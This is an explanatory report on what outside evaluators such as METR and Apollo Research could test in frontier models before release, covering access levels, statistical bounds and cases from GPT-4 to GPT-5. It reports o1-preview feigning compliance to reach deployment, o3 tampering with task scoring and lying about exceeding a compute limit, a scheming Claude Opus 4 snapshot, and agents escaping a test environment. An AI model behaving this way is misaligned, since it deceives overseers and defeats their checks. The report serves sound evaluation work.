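# What outside evaluators have said about their access to frontier AI models before release

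## What outside evaluators are given, and what each kind of access can show

External evaluators are organisations that test AI models they did not build. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, let some of these organisations use a new model for days or weeks before its public release. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. OpenAI has worked with outside testers in this way since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Developers use the results in release decisions and later cite them as evidence that the release was safe. The strength of that evidence depends on what the evaluator was given.

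### Who the evaluators are and where they report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its overseers. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation and set up a separate team to build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation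 and Standards for Super Intelligence, a change that Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described in November as recent. SecureBio works on biological risks and produces the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the external benchmarks that OpenAI names.

The public learns what these organisations did with a model from two sources. One is the system card, which the developer writes and publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It usually only summarises outsiders' work. The other is the evaluator's own report, which tends to be longer and more explicit about method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found system cards inconsistent: some mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, many leave out the methods, and some do not name the evaluators. An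 evaluator's own report is the better source where one exists, though the developer may have reviewed it before publication. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1 for confidentiality and accuracy before they were published.

The outside experts mentioned in a system card may have done quite different kinds of work. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders run their own tests, from reviews of its methods and from sessions in which specialists try out a model and fill in a survey. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version for harmful uses to estimate the worst case, and outsiders reviewed that work instead of repeating it. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure for such experiments. It changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments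 but still took the measurements itself.

Any access arrangement sets four things: the model the evaluator gets, the information that comes with it, the time available, and what the evaluator may publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of the first three, based on published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models. The taxonomy does not cover the right to publish, which is mostly set by contract.

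### The model

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Evaluators who start before release often get one of these. If training continues afterward, the copy they tested will differ from the one the public receives.

A model's safeguards affect what an evaluator can learn as much as its version does. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, may block prompts or answers. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A developer can remove this obstacle by switching the classifiers off or by supplying a helpful-only model, trained to answer any request, even harmful ones. It can also show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer, in edited or raw (unedited) form. Reading it helps an evaluator tell a model that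 lacks an ability from one that declined to use it or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to this text and reports that they found cases of sandbagging or scheming that they might not have been able to detect otherwise.

Charnock and colleagues classify all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or part of a word, or some of the activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data they choose. White-box access is full access to the internals, including the freedom to change activations and to fine-tune towards any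 objective. Usage varies, so the label alone doesn't show what access an evaluator had. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" refers to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the model's internals.

Log-probabilities can reveal rare behavior that sampling would probably miss. Suppose a model answers a forbidden request once in a thousand replies, always starting with "Sure", and otherwise refuses. An evaluator who samples 100 replies has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can see that one-in-a-thousand probability in a single query. This works when one word shows whether the model will comply, but much less well for a task that takes the model hours and thousands of steps.

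Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed, so an evaluator who has tried it can judge the limits of the model's abilities with more confidence. White-box methods go further by letting the evaluator alter the model's internal states and look for internal signs of, say, lying. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for these methods on the grounds that seeing a model behave well is weaker evidence than knowing that it behaves well for the right reason. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The evidence for its value comes from models whose weights are public.

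Some of that evidence suggests that the benefit of deeper access levels off. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, or probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how far into the target model it had access. In one task, the probes had to spot lies told by four open-weight language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, and layers further from the output added little. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, a larger probe helped, but more access did not always do so. Access to the internals was decisive, however, when the probes had to detect a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

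Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Charnock and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. For example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, since the first group weighs access against queries and compute, and the second weighs it against information and time. Charnock and colleagues also concede that log-probabilities can partly offset a short test. But the probes in the experiments learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled as lies or honest replies. Someone testing a new model for an unknown dangerous ability has no such labels, so I doubt the same trade-offs would hold.

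### Information, time and the right to publish

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer might share into four kinds: the contents of the training data, its plans for deploying the model, the methods and results of its own tests, and the safeguards it has put in place. Each affects how an evaluator interprets a result. If the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) forbids discussion of pathogens, a poor score on virology is weak evidence of what the model knows. For its own tests, a developer may give only an attestation, a statement of fact, perhaps just a yes or a no, that the evaluator relies on without checking. If it shares full reports and transcripts instead, the evaluator can see whether a low score came from the model or from a broken test.

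Time determines how much elicitation an evaluator can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools or further training. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it run commands, keep track of its progress and work through a long task. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks evaluators can run existing tests and find the obvious vulnerabilities, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold to suit the model or repeat runs that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Over a longer window, though, the model may change so much that the evaluator has tested a version the developer never releases.

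Contracts determine what evaluators may say afterwards. The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require evaluators to submit publications for its written approval. They also treat outputs as confidential if they come from a model, version or snapshot that is not yet publicly available. On a plain reading, results from an early checkpoint that OpenAI never releases stay confidential even after the finished model is released. A looser excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial findings about the publicly available version without approval, and ends the duty of confidence after two years except for trade secrets.

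OpenAI describes its review of evaluators' reports as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Evaluators have reason to want more assurance than that, because readers may need information that a company considers a trade secret to judge the risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reported that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators placed inside the companies, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Without that disclosure,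 readers cannot tell whether an evaluator found no problems or the company withheld the findings.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and the option to turn classifiers off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; the developer's assertions about its own tests; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
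| AL2 adds | Fine-tuning without filters; control over how the model samples its words; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 adds | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a custom objective; direct access to the classifiers | Contents of the training datasets; design of the developer's scaffold; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

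AL1 supports basic assurance, and its proposers think it may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. AL2 lets evaluators aim their tests better and attack the safeguards with some knowledge of how they work, which suits a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 probably gives the most accurate results, and the proposers suggest it when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They think frontier companies could provide AL2 now.

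Few outside evaluators get even AL1 access, although it is labelled "black-box" and "minimal information". Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators have only the access that ordinary users have, and Charnock and colleagues describe test periods of days, not weeks. Charnock and colleagues based their levels on what companies and evaluators have made public, so some private arrangements may well give evaluators more access than the public record shows.

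### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the evaluator knows it can do so, at least in that setup, regardless of how much time or effort went into the test. The result is a lower bound on the model's capability. When the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the test did not bring the ability out, in which case the result is a false negative. Developers who want to call a model safe to release usually need an upper bound, a justified claim that the model cannot exceed a given level of capability, and they have to base that claim on failures.

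Successes can also mislead, because the task may be easier than the real activity it stands for or the model may have found a shortcut to the answer. An evaluator can often catch these problems by reading the transcript, but the transcript of a failure does not show what the model could have done with a better prompt.

The number of runs matters more than one might expect. Suppose that a model has a probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with n straight failures, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

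p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task in all 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 26%, so an evaluator who stopped there could not conclude that the model is unable to do the task. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 failures with no successes, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300. A single success, however, is enough to show that the model can do the task.

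Even a 3% success rate may not be reassuring, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. At that rate, a hundred attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Whether that matters depends on the task, since a failed attempt to find a software flaw takes almost no time, while a failed attempt to grow a pathogen takes weeks. Evaluators who have only the public version of a model may be unable to run enough tests to get statistically significant results, because the rate of queries is limited.

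The other weakness, which more runs cannot fix, is that p describes one combination of checkpoint, scaffold and prompts. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the bound does not cover the later version. A better scaffold may raise the success rate even though the model has not changed. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. METR's time horizon has the same limitation. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon is an estimate for the model as METR ran it, and better elicitation could lengthen it.

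To state an upper bound on a model's capabilities, an evaluator must count the model's failures and also argue that the elicitation came close to the best anyone could do. That argument draws on a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, time to rebuild the scaffold and the developer's own results. An evaluator who lacks these has to leave out the bound or rely on the developer's word. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results show much beyond the specific settings of the test.

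Some risks also arise before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with employee-level access.

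## 2023 to May 2025: short tests of early model versions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had begun recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who gathered published statements about access with an AI model's help and spot-checked the result. The experts included a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. The team, which later became METR, connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and pass work to copies of itself. It then tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power on its own, copy itself to other machines and avoid shutdown. The versions that ARC tried were ineffective at these tasks.

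OpenAI described the limits of this result in GPT-4's system card. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and weaknesses in both areas had held back the versions that ARC tested. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either. Readers of the card therefore learned that earlier versions had failed with a simple scaffold and no special training, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had changed in the released model.

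### The complaint that companies hardly used evaluators

In 2024 a blogger who tracked the laboratories' safety practices complained that even this much access had become rare. The blogger wrote that, on the public record, METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety believed it had a standing arrangement to see models before release. The only recent case the blogger found was a model that Google DeepMind had shared with the UK institute, which got minimal access.

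The companies did use outsiders for red teaming, in which specialists try out a model to find harmful behavior. The blogger did not count this as evaluation, and roughly estimated that a red-teamer spends 10 hours with a model, while an evaluation team brings test suites that took 10,000 hours to build.

The complaint was slightly too strong, because the blogger had overlooked Gemini 1.5 Pro and later corrected the post. Google had given outside groups a checkpoint from February 2024 for "a number of weeks", as miclchen also records. The groups were paid, had black-box access, and could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked full time, while others spent one to three days a week on the model, so several weeks of access could mean only a few days of testing. OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, but the company released the model on 13 May, so about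 six weeks of the work came too late to affect the release.

Replies to the blogger described practical difficulties. Anthropic had written that working with METR took significant science and engineering support on its side. Someone with knowledge of the collaboration, speaking within the limits of a confidentiality agreement, said that Anthropic had been rebuilding the systems that serve its models while METR needed the model to stay online and answer quickly. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their contact people. These are problems of a first attempt, and a company should find it easier to set up access the next time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had nevertheless called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

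Another commenter had asked an employee of one laboratory about outside evaluators. The employee replied that they are very slow and that the company is far better at eliciting abilities from its own models. If that is right, the company holds the better evidence of what a model can do, and outsiders cannot check it. Giving evaluators more time and information would narrow the gap in eliciting abilities. One proposal in the same discussion was that once ten people inside a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

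### o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late August 2024 METR again had access to unreleased OpenAI models, this time o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, according to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2024). It stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI released the models three days later.

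METR ran the models as agents on multi-step tasks in virtual environments. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview scored below models that were already public. It wrote good code in one step and made sensible plans, but it struggled to use its tools and respond to feedback. METR then adapted the scaffold. In one version the agent chose among several options at each step, and in another the o1 models advised other models. With these changes, the agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they had probably removed an obstacle particular to o1-preview. A METR researcher later said the gain took only a few days of human effort.

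METR also tried the adapted agent on seven tasks meant to represent some of the hardest parts of AI research. The agent made real progress on two. This was somewhat less than the best public model achieved, but slow responses from OpenAI's servers made the comparison imprecise.

On these figures, o1-preview was no more capable as an agent than a publicly available model, and OpenAI rated its autonomy as low risk. METR did not treat the figures as an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It had seen strong reasoning and planning, and a little work on the scaffold had produced a large gain. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR expected better results from more computing power at run time or a small amount of fine-tuning. Scores were still rising after a few days of work, when the release schedule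 ended testing, so the final results depended heavily on the stopping date.

Apollo Research tested the same models for scheming. It placed o1-preview in artificial situations where the model's assigned goal conflicted with its developers' goals. In some of them, the model found evidence that it had already been deployed. Sometimes o1-preview followed the developers' wishes during testing and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to reach deployment to pursue its own goal later. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. It believed that o1-preview could not cause a catastrophe this way, but it called that belief subjective and said its tests, which involved only a modest effort at elicitation, could not definitively rule out a catastrophe. Apollo also reported that an earlier version with less safety training had searched its file system for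 signs of oversight before acting on its misaligned goal.

The gap between the tested and released versions appears in OpenAI's own measurements in the same card. OpenAI gave o1-preview a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. It ran two versions of the model, both safety-trained, and allowed 12 attempts at each puzzle.

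| Level of challenge | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| University | 0% | 0% |
| Professional | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The final model roughly matched a version without the added safety training, so the near-final model had apparently lost some ability that the final one kept. OpenAI judged that neither version reached its threshold for medium cybersecurity risk, and this judgement held because both had low professional-level scores. For a model near a threshold, a difference of this size could change the risk rating, and an evaluator with only the near-final version could not detect it.

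The red-teamers also worked on successive snapshots, between early August and mid-September. They wrote jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse, and wrote most of them against earlier versions. OpenAI then ran those prompts on o1-preview and found that it generally resisted them better. But people who write jailbreaks adjust them until they work on the model they are testing, so a later version may resist the old prompts and still fail against new ones written for it.

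Governments were also testing models by then. In November 2024 the UK and US AI safety institutes, the predecessors of AISI and CAISI, published the results of their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the test covered biological abilities, cyber abilities, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked. The institutes compared the model with GPT-4o, o1-preview and its own predecessor. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Anthropic had released the model in October, weeks before the institutes published their findings.

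Comparing a new model with those already on the market is easier for an evaluator than setting an upper bound on its abilities. If the new model is no better than what people already have, releasing it adds little risk, whatever its absolute limits are. But the comparison is fair only if the test brings out each model's abilities equally well. METR's work on o1-preview two months earlier is a reason for caution, because a scaffold that suited other models had made o1-preview look worse than it was.

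OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. METR found that, with a scaffold adapted to the model, it performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR again declined to treat the result as a good upper bound on the model's abilities. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's reasons from the system card. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, caused by problems such as tool misuse rather than a lack of ability. It did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, or other training details that would have helped it understand the model. Its first efforts to tailor the scaffold had again raised performance significantly. o1 had also solved a reasoning task that METR had not seen any public model solve.

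A rough calculation indicates how much the spurious failures could matter. A METR researcher wrote that the organisation used the word broadly, and that in work on earlier models perhaps half of such failures went away with a small amount of effort. Suppose that o1 was similar. Then a small effort could remove about 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of all failures. If the measured success rate is s, the improved rate would be

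s′ = s + 0.35 × (1 − s)

so a model that scored 40% would rise to 61%. This is generous, since a model that gets past a tool problem may fail at the next step for a real reason. Even so, a large part of the uncertainty came from missing information, and OpenAI could have supplied some of that information, such as the tool formats, in a short document. Charnock and colleagues, in their later taxonomy, put tool configurations in the middle of their three access levels.

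thezvi's main objection was about the version. He had noticed that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview in OpenAI's own card. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained publicly that the company had run some of these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. Roon added that OpenAI intends these evaluations to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. As thezvi pointed out, a certificate of that kind is worth little if it belongs to a weaker model than the one on sale. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released o1, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

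Thezvi had assumed that METR, at least, had tested the full o1, because its results were so strong. The METR researcher corrected him. OpenAI had given METR an earlier checkpoint, a fact in the public card that thezvi had missed despite being an attentive reader. METR had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, a stronger version that OpenAI offered alongside it.

One reply to thezvi's post proposed that an upper bound is reasonable when the evaluators have some advantage over the people who will use the model after release. Users will outnumber the evaluators and have months to find better prompts and scaffolds. The METR researcher noted that o1-preview had become substantially better at coding after its release because of scaffolds other people built. A helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune could make up for the evaluators' shorter time. OpenAI had given such an advantage to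 the experts in its own early tests of biological risk, but outside evaluators rarely received one.

### METR's case against relying on tests before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that even a good test just before a model's release misses some of the main dangers. METR thinks a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. A thief may steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an employee may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue unintended aims, during training or while staff use it for research. METR contrasts this with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which come before sale because the main risk falls on the customer. It says the same approach would work for AI if the risks came mostly from malicious customers or mass adoption.

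The timing matters because a company can withdraw a model from public or internal use, but once it has trained the model, somebody may steal the weights, even if the company never releases anything. METR therefore recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, strengthen security and monitoring, and publish how they decide whether to train larger models. It also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

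METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release. It expected this testing to prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking, and called it probably necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". The statement carries some weight because METR itself did pre-release testing. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a later example of harm that can happen before a model is released.

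### GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR's next test for OpenAI was shorter still. According to the GPT-4.5 system card, released on 27 February 2025, METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran "quick experiments" (OpenAI, 2025). METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. It used a scaffold it had optimised for o1, which may not have suited GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had improved that model mainly by making its initial training larger and had not taught it to reason at length as o1 does.

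This time, OpenAI shared some of its internal test results with METR and explained their context. METR's own measurements seemed in line with them, and METR thought that checking a developer's results this way was promising. The agreement makes a gross error in OpenAI's tests less likely, but both sides could have failed to bring out the same ability, and OpenAI chose which results to share. According to the card, tests of a fully trained model let outsiders give only "limited safety assurances". To give stronger ones, evaluators may need to test models during development, test for sandbagging and allow for known gaps in elicitation.

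OpenAI did not commission new human red teaming to test GPT-4.5 for jailbreaks. It reused prompts from the red teaming of earlier models and argued that they were still difficult enough to be informative. On prompts that testers had written against o3-mini, that model did by far the worst, giving acceptable answers only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, 51% for GPT-4.5 and 63% for o1. A second set, made for OpenAI's research tool deep research, did not show this pattern. Deep research gave acceptable answers 67% of the time, compared with 68% for o1 and 46% for GPT-4.5. Reused attacks may therefore make a new model look safer than it is, by an amount that varies with the attacks.

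Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month. According to miclchen, METR wrote that it had done most of its reported work on the model in a single week. When METR measured OpenAI's o3 in April, it also retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an updated set of tasks and found a time horizon of about 54 minutes. Later measurements can correct a hurried first result, but they arrive too late to inform the decision to release.

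### o3 and o4-mini

Shortly before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the press reported complaints from people who had tested its models. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 and found worrying abilities only after two months, but they had less than a week with o3. One o3 tester called the change "reckless".

These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and the figure of less than a week does not match what OpenAI and METR each published about METR's own test, though OpenAI may well have given different testers different amounts of time. The two months testers needed to find one ability in GPT-4 are more telling, because a test of two or three weeks would have missed it unless testers had become much faster. Evaluators in 2025 were somewhat faster because they had automated test suites that nobody had when GPT-4 was new. But those suites test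 for what their builders anticipated, not for surprises that emerge after two months of open-ended work.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The Decoder reported that the company pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. A former technical employee had called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then goes on developing, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its own figures for o1-preview seven months earlier do not fit that description well, since the final version solved nearly three times as many professional security challenges as the near-final one. That was a single comparison on an earlier model, and the o3 checkpoints may have been closer to the final version. Outsiders could not tell before the release,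 because only OpenAI had both versions.

Critics also pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but that the company gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

In the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR's test of o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, while METR wrote that it had worked "over only three weeks". Both can be true if OpenAI counted working days. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors as a group received early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but it described METR as evaluating earlier checkpoints. It again shared a subset of its internal results with METR.

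METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. In a passage that TechCrunch quoted, METR wrote that it had done the testing in "a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

METR also found, without having set out to measure it, that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts by manipulating how the task was scored. Researchers call this reward hacking. On a task that involved speeding up a computation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to replace the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero, which is sensible for measuring honest work but leaves open whether the model could have done the task properly.

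A model that games its scoring might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but cautioned that outputs might not show it. It thought reliable detection would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its scheming tests but still sometimes deceived people. In one scenario, the model was given 100 computing credits for a training job that needed more, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and told an administrator that it had stayed within the original allowance. Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm through scheming, but warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading a user about its mistake and leaving faulty code in place.

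Pattern Labs, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, tested o3 on 36 of its own challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion relies on the four hard challenges and on how well the company could draw out o3's abilities in the time it had.

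METR repeated its warning with the o3 results, writing that pre-deployment capability testing "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". It was working on better procedures, and that summer it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions for GPT-5, as described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Claude Opus 4 and a snapshot with a known fault

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot's ability and inclination to commit sabotage, partly to catch anything its own assessment might miss. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that snapshot inside the company or to the public.

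Anthropic published the finding in the system card with its explanation. The snapshot that Apollo received deferred far too readily to harmful instructions in the system prompt. Anthropic believed that this serious fault accounted for most, though not all, of Apollo's findings, and said that it later corrected the problem.

The explanation is plausible because of how Apollo builds its tests. Apollo usually places a goal in the system prompt, tells the model to pursue it at all costs, and creates a situation in which scheming is the best way to succeed, as it did with GPT-4.5. A model that obeys system prompts too readily will pursue such a goal harder than it should, so a high score could come from excessive obedience, a readiness to deceive, or both.

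Apollo's result was good evidence about the snapshot, and it showed that Anthropic's training could produce a model that behaves this way, which is useful to know about the next model. It could not show how the released Claude Opus 4 behaves, because that would require running the same scenarios on the corrected version. If the snapshot had schemed in 20 of 100 runs and the released model in 5, the correction and any other training in between would have removed three quarters of the behavior, and the remaining quarter would need another explanation. Without a second measurement by Apollo, readers had only Anthropic's word that it had fixed the fault.

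Testing an early snapshot can mislead in either direction. Tests of ability tend to make the released model look weaker than it is, as with GPT-4, o1-preview and o1. Tests of misbehavior can make the released model look worse behaved than it is, because the developer has not finished the safety training. The second error seems less dangerous because it overstates the risk, but it gives the developer a reason to discount the finding, which may be correct.

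Testing a model with a known fault also uses up the evaluator's time. One reader of the system card compared Apollo's test to an ordinary audit, in which a long list of obvious problems usually means that nobody had time to look for the subtle ones. Apollo could have missed scheming unrelated to the system prompt among the many cases related to it, or attributed it to the same fault. The reader agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and saw a benefit in releasing it early, because anyone could then test it. But the reader worried about blind spots, because Anthropic had hired Apollo to find what its own staff had missed, and the staff already knew about the fault that dominated the results.

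## August 2025 to early 2026: relying on the developer's answers

METR had declined to treat its results for o1-preview and o1 as upper bounds on what the models could do, partly because OpenAI held information that METR lacked. When it tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, METR sent OpenAI written questions and used the answers in its argument. This let it reach a firmer conclusion, but that conclusion rested partly on statements METR could not check.

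### GPT-5

OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR sent OpenAI an interim report with preliminary results on 1 August, about three weeks later, which was roughly as long as it had with o3. OpenAI then had six days to act on the results before it released the model on 7 August.

METR asked whether the model could bring about either of two developments that it regards as precursors of an AI takeover. One is AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other, which METR calls rogue replication, is AI systems obtaining the resources they need to run without humans and keeping anyone from shutting them down. METR thinks both can happen before a company releases a model, so it also considered "incremental" development by OpenAI after this model. This meant gains no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture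 or affordances (its tools and other means of action).

METR ran GPT-5 as an agent on software tasks. It knew how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly from contractors' attempts. It then fitted a curve relating task length to the model's success rate, and estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take 26 minutes.

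The first figure is not a ceiling. On a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the success rate on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)^k), where k = ln 4 / ln(t₅₀ / t₈₀)

With t₅₀ at 137 minutes and t₈₀ at 26 minutes, k is about 0.83, which implies that GPT-5 would complete about one in seven tasks that take a person 20 hours. In practice, it failed every attempt at two longer projects, which METR scored by hand.

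METR could also read GPT-5's chain of thought, and it used an AI monitor to search it for signs of sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. METR reported that the search helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and also exposed many cases of cheating. In wider work that summer, METR found that models that cheat on its tests know that users would not want them to. Evaluators can detect cheating from finished code, but they can rarely tell from the code what the model knew.

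A clean chain of thought is stronger evidence that a model had no hidden thoughts when those thoughts would have required difficult reasoning. METR gave models questions they could answer only with clues, and checked whether they disclosed using them. When a model needed to reason at length to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. An elaborate plan to fail should therefore be easier to catch than a simple habit of failing. However, training can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, and METR could not inspect GPT-5's training.

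### The assurance checklist

To cover that gap, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions about the model for OpenAI to confirm or deny. METR did not publish the exact wording, but it did publish a similar checklist that it sent to Anthropic that summer, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That version asks the developer to confirm, for example, that:

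- no training had silently reduced a dangerous ability;
- nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, and the monitoring would have caught it;
- the model did not do enough hidden computation between visible words to reason about something complex;
- METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance seen inside the company.

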